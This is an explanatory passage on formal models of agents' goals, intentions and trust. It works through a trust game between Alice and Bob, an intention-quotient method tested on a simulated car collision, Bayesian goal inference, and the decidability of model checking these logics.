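Suppose Bob is watching the less predictable Alice, who invests with probability 0.78 if she has the active goal and 0.36 if she has the passive one. Bob initially considers the two goals equally likely. When he sees her invest, the probability that she has the active *goal* rises from 0.5 to 0.68, and the probability that she has the active *intention* rises from 0.45 to 0.71. Her investment triples the odds on the active intention but multiplies the odds on the active goal by only about 2.2. With these two intentions, the factor for the goal could not exceed 3, even if her goal fully determined her intention. If both goals led to the active intention equally often, Bob would learn nothing about her goal from her investment.

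### Prior probabilities for another agent's attitudes

To use Bayes' rule, an observer needs some initial view of the other agent's mind. Huang and colleagues represent this view by *preference functions*, which in spite of their name have nothing to do with what anyone likes. Agent $A$ has two of them for each other agent $B$:

$$gp_{A,B} : S \to \mathcal{D}(\mathcal{P}(Goal_B)) \qquad\qquad ip_{A,B} : S \to \mathcal{D}(Int_B)$$

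In each state, one function gives the probability that $A$ assigns to each set of goals $B$ might adopt, and a second function does the same for $B$'s intentions. Both must give probability zero to any goals or intentions that aren't legal. The probabilities may come from experience, social norms or personal bias, and an agent with no information can treat every option as equally likely. Bob's initial belief that Alice is active with probability 2/3 comes from a function over goals.

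In Alice's preference functions for Bob, he is equally likely to be an investor or an opportunist. She thinks that once she has invested, an investor will adopt the intention to share with probability 3/4, and an opportunist never will.

Alice must also use the same probabilities in any two states that *Bob* can't tell apart. For example, the probabilities she assigns to his possible goals can't depend on whether she is active or passive, because he can't see her goal and so can't respond to it.

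Alice doesn't need a preference function for herself, because she can observe her own changes of mind. She calculates the probability that both players end with 20 dollars separately for each attitude she might have. It is 1/2 × 0.9 × 3/4, or about 34%, if she is active, and about 11% if she is passive. These figures differ from the 70% that Bob would calculate as an investor, because each player knows and assumes different things.

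### What Alice learns from Bob's move

Once Alice has invested, her preference functions give a probability for each combination of a goal and an intention:

| | Bob intends to share | Bob intends to keep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Opportunist | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Total | 3/8 | 5/8 | 1 |

Bob's two intentions have different pure strategies, so an observer can tell his intention for certain from his move. If he keeps the money, only the second column remains possible, and the probability that he is an investor falls from 1/2 to (1/8)/(5/8) = 1/5. If he shares it, that probability rises to 1.

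The second result depends on Alice's assumption that an opportunist never shares. If she is wrong, an opportunist who expects to play again can share once and permanently convince her that he is an investor, since no later evidence can lower a probability of 1 while goals stay fixed. If she instead allowed a one in twenty chance that an opportunist shares, seeing him share would raise her probability that he is an investor only to about 0.94, and she could still change her mind.

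The first result depends on what the figure of 3/4 represents. As an investor, Bob shares only if he is confident enough that Alice is active, and Alice may be unsure whether he will be that confident. If she learned that he had started out with a low opinion of her, and would keep the money even as an investor, she would expect both kinds of Bob to keep it. His keeping it would then leave the probability that he is an investor at 1/2.

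The difference grows over several rounds. Suppose Alice invests twice, with fresh money each time, and Bob keeps it twice. If an investor has a new 3/4 chance of sharing in each round, the probability that Bob is an investor falls to 1/5 and then to 1/17. If instead an investor has a 1/4 chance of never trusting her enough to share, and otherwise shares every time, she learns nothing new from the second refusal and the probability stays at 1/5. Preference functions take only the current state as input, so unless the state records more of the past, Alice has to treat each round as a new 3/4 chance. Huang and colleagues also define a history-dependent version, in which Alice multiplies her initial probabilities by the values of guards that she attributes to Bob and then rescales them to add up to 1.

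### Trust in ability and trust in willingness

Before Bob moves, Alice may want to know whether she can trust him to share. Huang and colleagues, following Falcone and Castelfranchi's theory of social trust, distinguish competence trust, which concerns Bob's ability to do the task, from disposition trust, which concerns his willingness to do it.

The model answers these questions with legal and possible intentions. Let $\psi$ be the task, and let $b_A(\rho)$ be the probability that $A$ assigns to a full history $\rho$, including the attitudes $A$ can't see. If everyone's intentions determine their strategies, then

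$$\text{ability} = \sum_\rho b_A(\rho)\, \max_{I\ \text{legal}} \Pr(\psi \mid \rho, I) \qquad\qquad \text{willingness} = \sum_\rho b_A(\rho)\, \min_{I\ \text{possible}} \Pr(\psi \mid \rho, I).$$

For each history that might be the real one, ability takes the *best* intention $B$ is allowed to adopt, and willingness takes the *worst* intention $B$ might actually adopt. Both then average over $A$'s uncertainty about the history. (These are the versions for asking whether trust is at least some amount. For "at most", the maximum and minimum change places.)

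Alice can also form a plain belief about how likely Bob is to share. The model calculates future probabilities from present attitudes, so Bob must already have an intention. Huang and colleagues therefore evaluate this belief just after he forms one and before he acts.

| | If Bob is an investor | If Bob is an opportunist | Alice's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in his ability to share | 1 | 1 | 1 |
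| Trust in his willingness to share | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Belief that he will share | 3/4 | 0 | 3/8 |

The paper swaps the two middle entries in the willingness row, so the opportunist appears to be the one who shares. Alice considers both cases equally likely, so the average is still 1/2.

Ability is higher than willingness because an opportunist is allowed to share but never would. Willingness is higher than belief because the calculation of willingness uses the fact that an investor in Bob's position is certain to share, whereas Alice's belief uses her own estimate of 3/4. Huang and colleagues attribute this gap to her inaccurate prior knowledge. If she knew Bob's guards and how confident he was in her, the history-dependent version of her preference function would raise her estimate from 3/4 to 1, and her belief would be 1/2, the same as willingness.

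She should decide whether to invest using only her belief about what Bob will do, which is a probability of 3/8. If she cares about money, investing is worth 20 × 3/8 = 7.50 dollars on average, less than the 10 dollars she already has. She would be indifferent if the probability were 1/2 and would invest if it were 1, but neither is her forecast.

Trust in willingness is also very sensitive to unlikely intentions. Suppose an investor adopted the intention to share 99 times in 100 and the intention to keep the other time. Keeping would then be a possible intention, so the minimum would be 0, and Alice's trust in his willingness would fall from 1/2 to 0. Huang and colleagues say that the two kinds of trust differ only when some legal intention isn't possible, but this doesn't follow from their definitions, because in this example both of the investor's legal intentions are possible, yet trust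 in his ability is 1 and trust in his willingness is 0.

### Whose knowledge trust in willingness depends on

Alice can't see which intentions Bob might adopt, yet her trust in his willingness depends on them. Huang and colleagues admit that this could seem unrealistic, but the calculation uses only the set of Bob's possible intentions, not their probabilities, so it doesn't assume that Alice knows his whole intention strategy.

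But Alice does not know even the set. Suppose Bob privately raises the confidence he requires before sharing from 0.7 to 0.9. After Alice invests, he is 86% sure that she is active, which is no longer enough, so he would keep the money even as an investor. Alice's trust in his willingness drops from 1/2 to 0, although she has seen nothing new and her beliefs about him have not changed. A quantity that can change like this is hard to call *her* trust. It is more like the trust she ought to have if someone told her how each kind of Bob behaves but not which kind he is.

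Huang and colleagues suggest an alternative definition that replaces Bob's possible intentions with Alice's own probabilities for them. Her trust in his willingness would then be 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 0 = 3/8, the same as her belief that he will share. This fixes the problem, but trust in willingness then adds nothing to an ordinary forecast. They keep the original definition partly because the alternative would require Bob to have probabilities for Alice's probabilities when he reasons about how far she trusts him.

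Another way to avoid hidden intentions is to assume that agents declare them. In *Formal Specification of Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems* (Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2024), every agent declares a fixed and consistent set of intended outcomes. An agent trusts a group to bring about an outcome if the outcome fits what every member intends and if, in every situation the agent can't rule out, the group has a joint action that guarantees it. Adding members to a group can therefore destroy trust. For example, if two agents intend an outcome and a third intends the opposite, an observer may trust the pair to bring it about but can't trust all three to do so.

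In this model an intention is separate from any strategy, so an agent can intend something it can't do. Trust is also all or nothing, so the model can't represent Alice's uncertainty about Bob. More importantly, an opportunist has a strong incentive to declare that he will share. Akintunde and colleagues acknowledge that finding out an agent's true intentions remains an open problem for artificial systems, and their definition assumes that this problem has been solved.

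### Scoring how far a policy aims at an outcome

Some observers have more information than Alice. After an accident involving a self-driving car, investigators may be able to examine its software and work out what it would do in any situation. But if the car learned to drive from data, its software probably contains no explicit list of intentions. *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis by Cano Córdoba (2025), proposes a way to measure how strongly such a system's behaviour indicates that it intended a particular outcome. Cano Córdoba, Samuel Judson and others presented an earlier version in a conference paper, *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023).

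The method treats the agent as a policy in a Markov decision process and an intention as a set of states the agent is trying to reach. From any given state, let $P_{\max}$ be the probability of reaching those states under the policy that is best at reaching them, $P_{\min}$ the probability under the policy that is best at avoiding them, and $P$ the probability under the agent's own policy. Then

$$\text{agency} = P_{\max} - P_{\min} \qquad\qquad \text{intention quotient} = \frac{P - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}.$$

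Agency measures how much the agent can influence the outcome. The intention quotient measures how much of that influence the agent uses to bring the outcome about. It ranges from 0, for an agent that does all it can to avoid the outcome, to 1, for an agent that does all it can to reach it. For instance, suppose Bob is sure to share. Alice can then make it certain or impossible that both players end with 20 dollars, so her agency over that outcome is 1. Her quotient is 0.9 if she is active and 0.3 if she is passive. If Bob is sure to keep the money, she can't affect this outcome, so her agency is 0 and her behaviour is no evidence of whether she intends it.

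Cano Córdoba scores a whole sequence of events by averaging the quotients of its states, giving more weight to states with more agency. Cano Córdoba also defines an agent as committed to an outcome if, from some point on, its quotient stays high whenever the outcome is still feasible and not yet assured. This resembles Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal, but an observer can check Cano Córdoba's condition without knowing what the agent believes.

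Cano Córdoba tests the method on a simulated collision in which a car on a wet street hits a pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck at a crossing. The model has about 120,000 states. The car's program makes it drive to the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it can, so the right verdict is known in advance. A verdict of intention requires an average agency of at least 0.5 and an average quotient of at least 0.75. To avoid comparing the car with unrealistically cautious drivers, the test excludes policies that stop when no pedestrian is within 15 metres.

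In the original sequence of events, the quotient was 0.73, but the agency was only 0.18 because the car could do little to change the outcome on a slippery road. The method therefore gave no verdict and generated similar collisions under different conditions. It varied how slippery the road was and where, how readily the pedestrian stepped out, and whether the truck blocked the view.

| Sequences analysed | Agency | Intention quotient |
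|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original) | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 11 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| 21 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

With 21 sequences, the method correctly classified the car's behaviour as evidence of an intention to hit the pedestrian. The agency value only just reached its threshold, and a threshold of 0.6 would have made the result inconclusive. Cano Córdoba describes the thresholds as reasonable but arbitrary choices that the parties to a real case should agree on beforehand. The figures for 6 or more sequences are averages over five runs.

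A high quotient doesn't show whether an agent intends an outcome or only causes it as a side effect. When Bob keeps the money, he ends with 40 dollars and Alice ends with nothing. Both statements are true in exactly the same final state, so his quotient for each is 1. But he may want only the 40 dollars and regret Alice's loss, just as the dentist's patient wants the filling and not the pain. Investigators could look for situations that separate the two outcomes, such as one where Bob could take the same profit without costing Alice anything. The trust game contains no such situation, so no amount of data about his policy in that game would settle the question.

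### Goals behind plans that fail

The intention quotient also assumes that an agent with an intention is reasonably good at carrying it out. Cano Córdoba expects the agent's policy to stay close to the best one even with imperfect training, competing goals and an inaccurate picture of the environment. But people sometimes plan so badly that they make their own goals impossible to reach.

In an invented example, a woman in a seaside town has 10 dollars and wants to visit either an island or a cinema. The ferry to the island costs 8 dollars. She could walk to the pier, but she takes a bus there for 4 dollars and then can't afford the ferry. If she was always going to take the bus, her probability of reaching the island was 0, but it could have been 1. Her agency was therefore 1 and her intention quotient was 0. By this measure she was doing her best to avoid the island, although most people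 who watched her would conclude that she wanted to go there.

*Bayesian goal inference* can reach the same conclusion if the observer models how she plans separately from what she wants. The observer starts with a probability for each goal, estimates which plans someone with that goal might make, including bad ones, and then asks how likely each plan is to produce the observed actions:

$$P(G \mid x) \;\propto\; P(G) \sum_{\text{plans } q} P(q \mid G)\, P(x \mid q)$$

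The symbol $\propto$ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. This is the same calculation as Alice's, with plans in place of intentions.

Suppose a woman wants either to visit the island or to go to the cinema, and the two goals are equally likely at first. If she wants to visit the island, there is a 30% chance that she plans only as far as the pier and takes the bus. If she wants to go to the cinema, there is a 2% chance that she gets on that bus by mistake. Seeing her on the bus then raises the probability that she wants to visit the island to 0.30/0.32, or about 94%. An observer who assumed perfect planning couldn't explain why she took the bus, since a perfect planner wouldn't take it for either goal. An observer who treated every mistake as a random slip, equally likely under either goal, would stay at 50%. The failed plan is evidence of her goal only because people with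 one goal are more likely to make that mistake than people with the other.

This flexibility also makes goals harder to infer, because almost any action is compatible with almost any goal if the observer allows for bad enough planning. An apparent mistake may also be a good plan for a goal the observer hasn't considered. Suppose the woman might also want to meet a friend at the pier, in which case she would take the bus nine times in ten. The observer starts by giving this goal a 10% chance and the other two 45% each. Seeing her on the bus now makes the island only 58% likely and the friend 38%. The observer can't tell from the bus ride alone whether she has planned badly for one goal or well for another. If she then walks up to the ferry counter and starts counting her money, the island becomes much more likely again.

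## Whether behaviour can be computed from the model

An observer who knows an agent's attitudes and the rules by which they change may still be unable to work out what the agent will eventually do. Huang and colleagues study this as a problem in *model checking*, in which an algorithm takes a finite description of a model and decides whether the model has a precisely stated property, such as "there is at most a 10% chance that Bob ever keeps the money".

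### When attitudes never change

If no agent ever changes its goals or intention, the deterministic behaviour assumption turns the game into a Markov chain. Theorem 1 in the paper gives the difficulty of then checking properties that don't mention beliefs or trust. This difficulty depends on how complicated the properties can be. In the simpler of two logics, each statement about the future has its own probability, as in the example about Bob. The richer logic can combine several statements under one probability, for example "there is at least a 90% chance that Alice invests infinitely often and Bob keeps the money only finitely often".

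Checking is *PTIME-complete* for the simpler logic, so the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Doubling the size might multiply the time by eight, for example. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any other in its class. For the richer logic, checking is *PSPACE-complete*, so the memory it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, but the known algorithms can take exponentially long. This is less of a problem in practice, because the exponential growth comes from the length of the property, and most properties people want to check are short. Programs such as PRISM and Storm already check properties of this kind on Markov chains.

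The theorem requires a finite chain, so it doesn't cover cases where Bob's strategy relies on an ever-growing count of past rounds. It also assumes constant attitudes, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge are often unrealistic. This assumption excludes the model's most interesting feature, that agents change their minds when their beliefs change.

### What we can always calculate

Suppose Bob is an investor who plays many rounds and revises his intention each time, using the guards described earlier. After any *given* history, we can still compute his next move in finitely many steps, as in the six-round example.

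We can also forecast Bob's behaviour a fixed number of rounds ahead. Under the assumptions of that example, when Alice invests in round 20, Bob shares if and only if she has invested in at least 13 of the 20 rounds. Given that she invests in round 20, the probability that she has met this condition is more than 99.9% if she is active and about 0.3% if she is passive.

In this forecast, Bob can change his mind in every round. Probabilities in Huang and colleagues' logic assume fixed attitudes, so a formula for the same forecast would have to spell out each change of intention. Writing such a formula is tedious but possible for twenty rounds, and impossible for an unlimited number.

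### Why there is no general algorithm

Adding Bob's belief to the state doesn't get us back to a finite Markov chain, because even in this simple game his belief can take infinitely many values. After *m* investments and *n* withholdings, his odds that Alice is active are 2 × 3<sup>m</sup>/7<sup>n</sup>, and each combination of *m* and *n* gives a different number. Huang and colleagues define a general version of the game whose states are an agent's beliefs, and it has the same problem.

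Model checking for the full logic, which includes beliefs and trust, is undecidable (Theorem 5), meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every model and every property. Deriving agents' rules for adopting goals and intentions from their guards is also undecidable (Theorem 4). Both results hold even if the formulas mention only one agent's beliefs.

The proofs use a kind of machine called a *probabilistic automaton*. A small example is a box containing a lamp that a watcher can't see. The lamp is off at first. The box makes high and low clicks at random. If the lamp is off, a high click turns it on with probability 1/2; if it is on, a high click does nothing. A low click always switches the lamp to the opposite state.

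| Clicks so far | Probability that the lamp is on |
|---|---|
| high | 0.5 |
| high, low | 0.5 |
| low, high | 1 |
| high, high, low | 0.25 |

In this box, one low click is enough to make the watcher at least 90% sure that the lamp is on. In general, a probabilistic automaton can have any finite number of hidden states and any finite number of different clicks. The *emptiness problem* is whether some sequence of clicks gives a chosen set of hidden states a total probability of at least some threshold. This problem is undecidable, a result that Huang and colleagues take from a 1971 textbook by Azaria Paz.

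The proof of Theorem 5 turns an automaton into a game with a single agent, the watcher, who has only one action. Each state of the game records the latest click and the automaton's hidden state, and the watcher observes only the click. All clicks are equally likely whatever the hidden state is, so the watcher learns nothing from a click about where the automaton was before. After any sequence of clicks, the watcher's belief therefore equals the probability that the automaton assigns. The property to be checked is that the watcher could at some point believe, with at least the threshold probability, that the automaton is in one of the chosen states. This property holds exactly when the sequence of clicks sought in the emptiness problem exists, so an algorithm that could check it for every game would also solve the emptiness problem.

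The proof of Theorem 4 adds an intention that the watcher may adopt only when this belief reaches the threshold. Whether the watcher could ever adopt the intention is then the same undecidable question. So there is no general method for finding out whether an agent will ever be able to form a given intention, even if we know its guards exactly.

Trying every sequence of clicks, shortest first, will eventually confirm the answer if it is yes. If the answer is no, the search goes on for ever, and there is no general rule for when to give up. The watcher's intentions still follow from its beliefs by a simple rule, so attitudes can determine behaviour even when we have no way to answer every question about that behaviour.

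In both proofs, the difficulty comes from tracking the state of a machine, which the watcher can't see and which keeps changing over an unlimited time. Neither proof involves hidden attitudes, and the proof of Theorem 5 doesn't use goals or intentions. A model that merged goals and intentions into one attitude, but kept the same beliefs, would be just as undecidable.

The repeated trust game is easier because Alice's attitudes, the hidden fact in that game, don't change. The order of her moves therefore doesn't affect Bob's belief, whereas the order of the clicks strongly affects the watcher's. If Alice is active, the logarithm of Bob's odds rises by about 0.79 per round on average, so with probability 1 an investor shares every time she invests from some round on. If she is passive, it falls by about 1.03 per round on average, and he eventually keeps the money every time. Particular models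 like this one can be solved even though undecidability rules out a single method for all models.

### Three restricted versions

Huang and colleagues announced the undecidability result in 2017, along with restrictions that make the problem decidable. The 2019 paper describes three decidable fragments of the full logic, with proofs.

| Fragment | What it can ask about | What it gives up | Difficulty |
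|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded (BPRTL\*) | a fixed number of steps ahead | "ever" and "always" | at least as hard as any PSPACE problem, at most exponential time |
| Long-run (PRTL<sub>1</sub>\*) | one agent's beliefs over an unlimited future | guards, beliefs about beliefs, the probability of a future belief | PSPACE-complete |
| Certainty (PQRTL<sub>1</sub>\*) | whether an agent eventually becomes certain of a lasting fact | guards, degrees of belief below 1 | polynomial time |

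The procedures for all three assume that agents behave deterministically, so the trust game needs a small change before they can be applied to it. For example, we could give Alice a single action with a random result and move her probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 into the transition function.

The **bounded fragment** is the only one of the three that can handle guards, so it is the only one in which Bob's beliefs can determine his intention. The algorithm expands each state to record everything the agents have observed so far, so it can evaluate beliefs from the state alone. The number of possible records grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the agents' observations can combine in ten ways at each step, there are up to a million records of six steps and a trillion of twelve. For any fixed property, though, the algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

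Changes of intention do contribute to the difficulty here. Huang and colleagues show that the fragment is PSPACE-hard by describing a game in which two agents take turns setting true-or-false variables by changing their intentions. One agent tries to make a logical formula true whatever the other does, and deciding whether this is possible is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

Most questions about the single-round trust game belong in this fragment, because the game ends after two moves. One is whether Alice, having invested, can trust Bob's willingness to share to a degree of at least 1/2. The paper's formula for this trust isn't quite in the form the fragment requires, because it doesn't attach a probability directly to Bob's next move. We can fix this by asking about Alice's trust that Bob is *certain* to share next. Bob's strategies are pure, so the value is still exactly 1/2, and the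 property is true.

The long-run fragment includes the property "Bob could at some point become more than 80% sure that Alice is active". This is true in the single-round game, because Alice's investment raises his belief to 86%. But we can't use the fragment to ask whether he would then share, since that depends on his guards. We also can't ask for the *probability* that he becomes more than 80% sure, because the fragment doesn't allow statements about beliefs inside statements about probability.

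The fragment also restricts the game. If play returns to the same state, and the agent still considers the same states possible, its beliefs must have the same values as before. Huang and colleagues trace undecidability to probability flowing back and forth between hidden states, and the restriction excludes such changes. It also excludes the repeated trust game. In the six-round example, the state after Alice invests is the same in rounds 1 and 4, and Bob considers both kinds of Alice possible each time, but his belief that she is active is 0.86 in round 1 and 0.27 in round 4. The restriction rules out this kind of learning, which is much of what the model is for.

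Properties in the **certainty fragment** all have the form "whenever a certain fact is true, there is at least (or at most) a given probability that the agent will eventually be certain of it", or the same form with complete trust in place of certainty. The fact must stay true once it is true. One such property is "Whenever Alice is active, there is at least a 90% chance that Bob will eventually be certain that she is". This property is false in the single-round game, because a passive Alice might make either of the moves that an active one might make.

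The answer is less clear if the rounds go on for ever. Bob's belief that Alice is active then approaches 1 without reaching it, so by the paper's definition of belief he never becomes certain. But the algorithm compares two copies of the game that produce the same observations, one where the fact is true and one where it is false, and counts the agent as permanently uncertain only if each sequence of observations is equally likely in both copies. Active and passive Alices invest at different rates, so the algorithm seems to treat Bob as eventually certain. In either case, the fragment can't express whether his belief is above 0.7, which is what matters for his behaviour.

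### Forgetting, approximation and software

Huang and colleagues had not built a model checker when they published the 2019 paper, but they describe building one as the natural next step. They would start with the bounded fragment because they consider the restrictions on the other two fragments too strong to be practical.

They also suggest making agents forget. People remember recent events better than old ones, and the problem becomes decidable if agents discard memories that are old enough. Suppose Bob applies his initial odds of 2 to 1 to the last three rounds only, including the present one. Once three rounds have passed, his belief that Alice is active can take just four values:

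| Investments in the last three rounds | Bob's belief that Alice is active |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.01 |

An investor with this memory shares if Alice has just invested and also did so in at least one of the two rounds before. That rule needs only a few extra states, so the game can become a finite Markov chain again. But forgetting also changes Bob's behaviour. In round 5 of the six-round example, a Bob with perfect memory was 52% sure of Alice and kept the money. The forgetful Bob no longer remembers that she withheld in round 2, so he is 72% sure and shares. Whether limited memory makes the model better or worse depends on how people remember, so it shouldn't be chosen only because it simplifies the calculation.

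Another option is to accept approximate answers. *Modelling human-like decision making and social trust using probabilistic programming*, an Oxford thesis, proposes a related framework called cognitive stochastic multiplayer games. It models people as motivated by mental as well as physical goals and expresses trust in terms of beliefs. One of its aims is to help robots predict what people will do and notice when people trust a machine too much. In probabilistic programming, the modeller writes the model as a program that makes random choices, and general-purpose software calculates or estimates the probabilities of the results.

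Simulation can estimate probabilities quite precisely for a fixed number of rounds. If we simulate the repeated trust game 10,000 times, the proportion of runs in which Bob shares in round 20 will usually be within one percentage point of the true probability. But simulation can't show that something will *never* happen, because every run has to stop at some point.
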